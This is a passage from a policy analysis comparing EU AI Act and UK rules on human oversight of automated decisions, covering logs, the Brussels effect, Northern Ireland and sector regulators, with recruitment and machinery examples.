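
| | UK transparency records | AI Act register | AI Act logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies covered? | No | Yes, mainly as providers | Yes |
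| Who can see them? | The public | The public, except for entries on policing and migration | The organisation, and authorities on request |
| What could they show about review? | How the body describes the human's role | What the system is for, but little about individual reviews | Who opened a case and when, if the provider designs the logs to record it |

A public description of human review can be accurate and still leave out what reviewers do in practice. The employers in the ICO's study could have accurately described their dashboards and training without mentioning that managers skipped the candidates marked red. Logs could show this if they recorded which applications a manager opened and for how long. But a manager can leave an application open while doing something else, so even a detailed log would not prove that anyone had read it.

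The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, where logs must identify the people who verified each result. An authority could then at least check whether two different people took part. The Act does not explicitly require a record of the recruiter's final choice when a tool ranks job applicants. Neither the AI Act nor the British register requires organisations to publish how often reviewers override a system.

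### Whether practice is more alike than the law

Human review probably differs less between the EU and the UK in practice than in law. A Polish clerk short of time, a British hiring manager with thousands of applications and a Home Office official who must justify every rejection all had a reason to accept the software's answer. These pressures come from workload and process design, and changing the legal test does not remove them.

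The evidence is too uneven to show how similar practice is in the EU and the UK. The Polish and Spanish figures are override rates from public systems, some of them more than a decade old. The British studies describe private recruitment and finance in the last few years, but do not report override rates or show how many of the software's errors reviewers caught. A fair comparison would need employers in both places to use the same tool on similar applications, with an independent check of the candidates they rejected.

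Any similarity may also be temporary. British employers that follow the ICO's advice can stop asking managers to click through the candidates marked red and instead tell applicants that software rejected them, while French employers still need a GDPR exception to reject applicants this way.

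## Arguments for and against convergence

Shared international commitments and the incentive to sell in the EU market are reasons to expect EU and UK rules on AI to converge. Some changes also suggest that the EU is moving towards the British approach. However, the UK relies on separate regulators and has a looser rule on automated decisions, which both count against convergence. For human oversight, the EU market is the best reason to expect convergence, but it affects the design of software much more than the training and workload of the people who use it.

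### Shared treaties and principles

The EU and UK both signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 and that the UK has not. A Council of Europe leaflet lists 21 signatories and one ratification. According to the Law Gazette, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from the organisation's member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three member-state ratifications are still missing and the convention is not in force.

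British ratification of the convention might change little. The convention requires adequate oversight of AI, suited to the context and the risk, but lets each party choose how to provide it. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. When a peer asked in the House of Lords on 23 June 2026 when the UK would ratify, the minister gave no date and said that countries have broad discretion over how to implement the convention, "including sector-led regulation", according to the record in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance* (2026). The EU and UK could therefore both comply without changing what they currently require of recruiters or radiologists, for example.

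The EU and UK both endorse the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Since a revision in 2024, the principles have included human oversight and ways to override a harmful system safely, which is close to what Article 14 of the AI Act requires of providers. But the principles are not binding, so a government can endorse them without placing a duty on anyone.

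Shared commitments have not prevented the two regimes from moving apart. Parliament relaxed the rule on automated decisions in 2025, after the UK had signed the convention. When the UK signed, the Ministry of Justice said that the convention would lead to enhanced laws. The argument from shared principles would look stronger if the UK adopted a new oversight duty in order to ratify.

### The Brussels effect

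Gikay (2024) points out in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK’s incrementalism* that British companies that sell AI systems in the EU have to comply with the AI Act. The "Brussels effect", a theory by Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford, predicts that companies will often follow strict EU rules in other markets too, because making one product is cheaper than making several.

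Bradford's theory applies only under certain conditions. The EU must have a large market and the capacity and will to regulate strictly. The rules must cover something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as sales to European consumers. It must also be difficult or expensive for companies to make separate versions for different markets. The AI Act meets most of these conditions, but making separate versions of software may not be difficult or expensive.

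The UK government expects something like the Brussels effect in machinery. In its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade predicts that most machinery businesses will comply with the EU's AI requirements because they sell mainly to the EU, though it thinks few machines currently meet the high-risk threshold. The effect should be weaker for a lender whose software scores British customers using British credit records. In medicine, Britain's acceptance of EU-certified devices strengthens the effect.

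The effect's reach also depends on the type of oversight measure. Article 14, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, lets providers build measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A British buyer automatically gets only the built-in ones. The example in the table is a recruitment tool designed for the EU and sold to an employer in Leeds.

| Oversight measure | Would the Leeds employer get it? |
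|---|---|
| Override and stop controls | Very likely, because removing them saves almost nothing |
| A screen that hides the score until the recruiter records a view | Only if British customers accept the extra time |
| Automatic logs | Probably, but the AI Act would not require the employer to keep them |
| Instructions on the tool's known weaknesses | Yes, but the AI Act would not require the employer to follow them |
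| Trained recruiters with authority to disagree | Only if the employer provides them |
| Enough time for each application | Only if the employer provides it |

If hiding the score adds 30 seconds to each application, a Leeds employer with 10,000 applications would save about 83 hours by having the feature switched off, and the provider could probably add a regional setting for this cheaply. Removing an override button would save little time. The Brussels effect may therefore spread features that take users little time, but not those that make them stop and think.

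Facial recognition shows the same limit. The Act's preamble says it could be enough for the system's logs to record automatically that two people verified a match. A British shop that bought the software might get two confirmation boxes, but one security guard could fill in both unless British law or the contract required a second reviewer.

After December 2027, researchers could test Bradford's prediction by comparing the settings of the same recruitment tool in France and the UK. If providers routinely switched off the slower checks for British customers, the prediction would be wrong about an important part of oversight. Identical settings would support the prediction, but they would not show how many applications each recruiter has to read in an hour.

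### Whether the AI Act applies in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods under the Windsor Framework, the part of the Brexit settlement designed to avoid a hard border on the island of Ireland. A joint EU-UK committee decides whether to add new EU laws to the framework's list. It adopted a decision on AI on 10 November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026) describes the decision as adding a newly adopted EU act to the list.

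The AI Act now extends to Northern Ireland, but probably only in part. The EU's 2025 draft decision, published on EUR-Lex, covered provisions that set conditions for placing products on the market and provisions on services that may affect the free movement of products. If the final decision kept that wording, Article 14 would apply to products, because it governs their design before sale. Article 26 is less certain to apply, because it governs what a hospital or employer does after buying the system. A hospital in Belfast could therefore have the EU's legal protection for the design of an X-ray tool while remaining as free as a hospital in Leeds to decide its radiologists' training and workload.

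Extending the Act to Northern Ireland may also affect trade within the UK. A Leeds developer with no customers in the EU might have to meet Article 14 to sell a product in Belfast. But Northern Ireland has only about 3% of the UK's population, so some developers may prefer to give up that market. If many did, Northern Ireland would have fewer products to choose from, while products in the rest of the UK would stay the same.

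When the European Commission proposed the change, the lawyer Barry Scannell called it "more symbolic than strictly necessary", because Northern Irish companies that planned to sell AI products in the EU already had to comply (Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*). His view is reasonable for exporters, but the change matters more for companies that sell only within the UK.

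Northern Ireland will also normally follow later changes to the parts of the Act that apply there. The Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that amendments to EU laws on the list apply unless the UK government blocks them within two months. It can do so only if at least 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, from two or more parties, ask it to. The amendment must also have a lasting and significant effect on everyday life there, among other conditions. In August the committee concluded that the Digital Omnibus's changes to machinery rules would have no such effect. It received no responses to its public survey on those changes.

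### Whether UK-EU talks cover AI

The wider UK-EU talks offer little sign of a common AI regime. *The UK-EU reset and the role of devolution* (Deb, 2026), a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly, identifies three areas for possible agreements: emissions trading, energy, and food and plant health. The planned European Partnership Bill would allow the UK government to extend the same arrangements to future treaties, so ministers could use it for an AI treaty if they negotiated one.

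EU and UK leaders met in Brussels on 20 November. The opening sections of their *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (Council of the EU, 2026) reaffirm the Windsor Framework and cover security and foreign policy, but do not mention AI. A proposal to negotiate on AI products or to recognise each other's assessments would be the clearest evidence that the governments want their rules to converge.

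### Different laws behind similar advice

British regulators often ask for much the same oversight as the EU, but with less legal force. *UK AI Governance at a Crossroads* (Unver and Odusola-Stevenson, 2025), which examines healthcare, education and legal services, reports that the Department for Education's guidance emphasises meaningful human oversight of automated decisions. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England, wants them to show that AI supports clinical judgement rather than replacing it.

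Suppose universities in Lyon and Leeds use software to rank applicants. Both may tell admissions staff to read each application and question the ranking. The AI Act lists university admissions as high-risk, so from December 2027 the provider of Lyon's software must enable staff to override it, and the university must give them training and authority. For oversight in Leeds, the university relies mainly on guidance and its own policies.

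The argument that a single statute makes the difference would look weaker if British regulators enforced their guidance through other powers. For example, if an inspector regularly penalised hospitals for overloading the staff who check AI results, those hospitals would face much the same pressure as under Article 26.

Data protection law provides stronger evidence of divergence. The UK's looser rule on automated decisions is already in force, whereas the Brussels effect on AI oversight is still a prediction.

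The UK could still move back towards the EU's approach without passing an AI Act. The lead article in Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) notes that new rules and delegated powers are already changing organisations' position, even though the promised AI Bill has not appeared. Ministers could use one such power to define meaningful human involvement strictly, but organisations could still leave the decision to software if they offered the safeguards. The main divergence would remain unless the UK restricted automated decisions again or the EU allowed them more widely.

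### Whether the UK's approach is more adaptable

Gikay argues that the UK should keep an incremental approach, in which regulators develop rules for their own sectors over time. He objects to the AI Act's sorting of systems into fixed categories, which he thinks leads to too much regulation of some uses and too little of others. He attributes this design largely to the EU's wish to match its existing product safety laws.

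EU law treats a tool that ranks applicants for two Saturday jobs at a café as high-risk, but not one that prices car insurance for a million drivers. A British regulator could ask more of the insurer if its prices caused serious harm, and less of the café. Gikay defends the current UK system only in part. He wants it to adopt a general principle for judging risk in context, and he argues that regulators should consider how often a feared harm occurs.

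Gikay's criticism of the AI Act's scope is stronger than his criticism of its oversight rules. Article 14 already requires oversight measures to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a café and a large employer need not use the same measures. The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list. The EU amended the Act in under eight months once it decided that the timetable was unworkable. This shows that a statute can change quickly, but it also supports Gikay's view that the original design was too rigid.

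Critics of the UK approach think its flexibility leaves too many gaps. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, wants clearer and better coordinated rules, and stronger accountability than the existing regulators provide, according to Unver and Odusola-Stevenson. In a 2023 report, the institute identified recruitment as one of the areas that regulators do not monitor comprehensively. Recruitment has no sector regulator to check, for example, whether an employer that allows recruiters 12 seconds per application is giving them enough time.

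Unver and Odusola-Stevenson find that UK regulators' approaches vary in scope and maturity, so organisations face inconsistent expectations. The government promised central support to coordinate the regulators, but with no enforcement powers. They propose minimum statutory duties for regulators, a lead coordinating body and clearer lines of accountability, without replacing the whole system. A duty on regulators to set oversight rules would bring the UK somewhat closer to the EU while leaving the details to each sector.

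Recruitment is a practical test of both arguments. The ICO has found that many employers probably let software reject applicants without providing the required safeguards. If those employers change their practice before the AI Act's high-risk rules begin, defenders of the UK approach will have a good example of its adaptability. But the UK's flexible powers will have done little for applicants if, in 2028, managers are still dismissing low-scoring candidates at a glance and the safeguards are still missing.

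British recruiters, unlike lenders, have no sector regulator. If independent checks found that recruiters reviewed applications as carefully as lenders reviewed loans, that would suggest the lack of a regulator matters less than the critics think.

### Whether the EU is moving towards the UK

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade comes close to arguing that the EU has adopted a British idea. Its memorandum describes the EU as "moving to a sectoral approach for the regulation of AI in machinery", which covers one industry rather than the whole AI Act. But the EU has also postponed the high-risk rules, softened the AI literacy duty and allowed the Commission to limit some requirements where a sector's own law offers enough protection. Together, these changes make the EU regime look less uniform than in 2024.

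The machinery rules show how much of Article 14 can remain when oversight requirements move from the AI Act to sector-specific law. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery law that reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight. A manufacturer of an industrial robot that uses AI for a safety function could therefore still have to let a worker understand, override and stop it. That duty would bind manufacturers across the EU, whereas British regulators can choose whether to set a comparable rule.

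As with vehicles, less of Article 26 may apply to machinery. The department's list of AI Act provisions that the machinery rules must reflect includes record-keeping, quality management and monitoring after sale, but not the deployer's duties. A factory would still have to train its workers under general workplace safety law, but it might have no specific duty to give the person overseeing the robot's AI the authority and support that Article 26 requires. In this respect, the EU's machinery rules would resemble the British approach.

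Digital rights groups, including EDRi, have attacked the EU's wider simplification programme as a rollback of people's rights. The delay supports their concern, because a job applicant in Lyon has to wait 16 months longer for the AI Act's oversight duties and gets no British-style regulator in the meantime. By contrast, Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, in an assessment published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, calls the Omnibus "a targeted simplification" that preserves strong safeguards.

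Delay also makes the two regimes look more alike than they will be. Neither the Lyon employer nor the Leeds employer has to follow Article 26 before December 2027, when it is due to apply to the Lyon employer only. The resemblance would be harder to dismiss as temporary if the EU postponed the rules again or, as the Commission has already proposed, moved medical devices out of the Act's directly applicable requirements. If the high-risk rules start on time and national authorities begin to fine employers for poor oversight, the claim that the EU is adopting the British approach will be difficult to defend.

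Machinery law could also bring the UK closer to the EU. The UK government plans to update Great Britain's machinery law in line with the EU's 2023 regulation and says it will consider AI requirements as part of that work, but it has not committed to copying the EU's new AI provisions. If it did copy them, British machinery law would contain something close to Article 14, and British factories would have a legal guarantee that their robots came with the same oversight controls as those in the EU.
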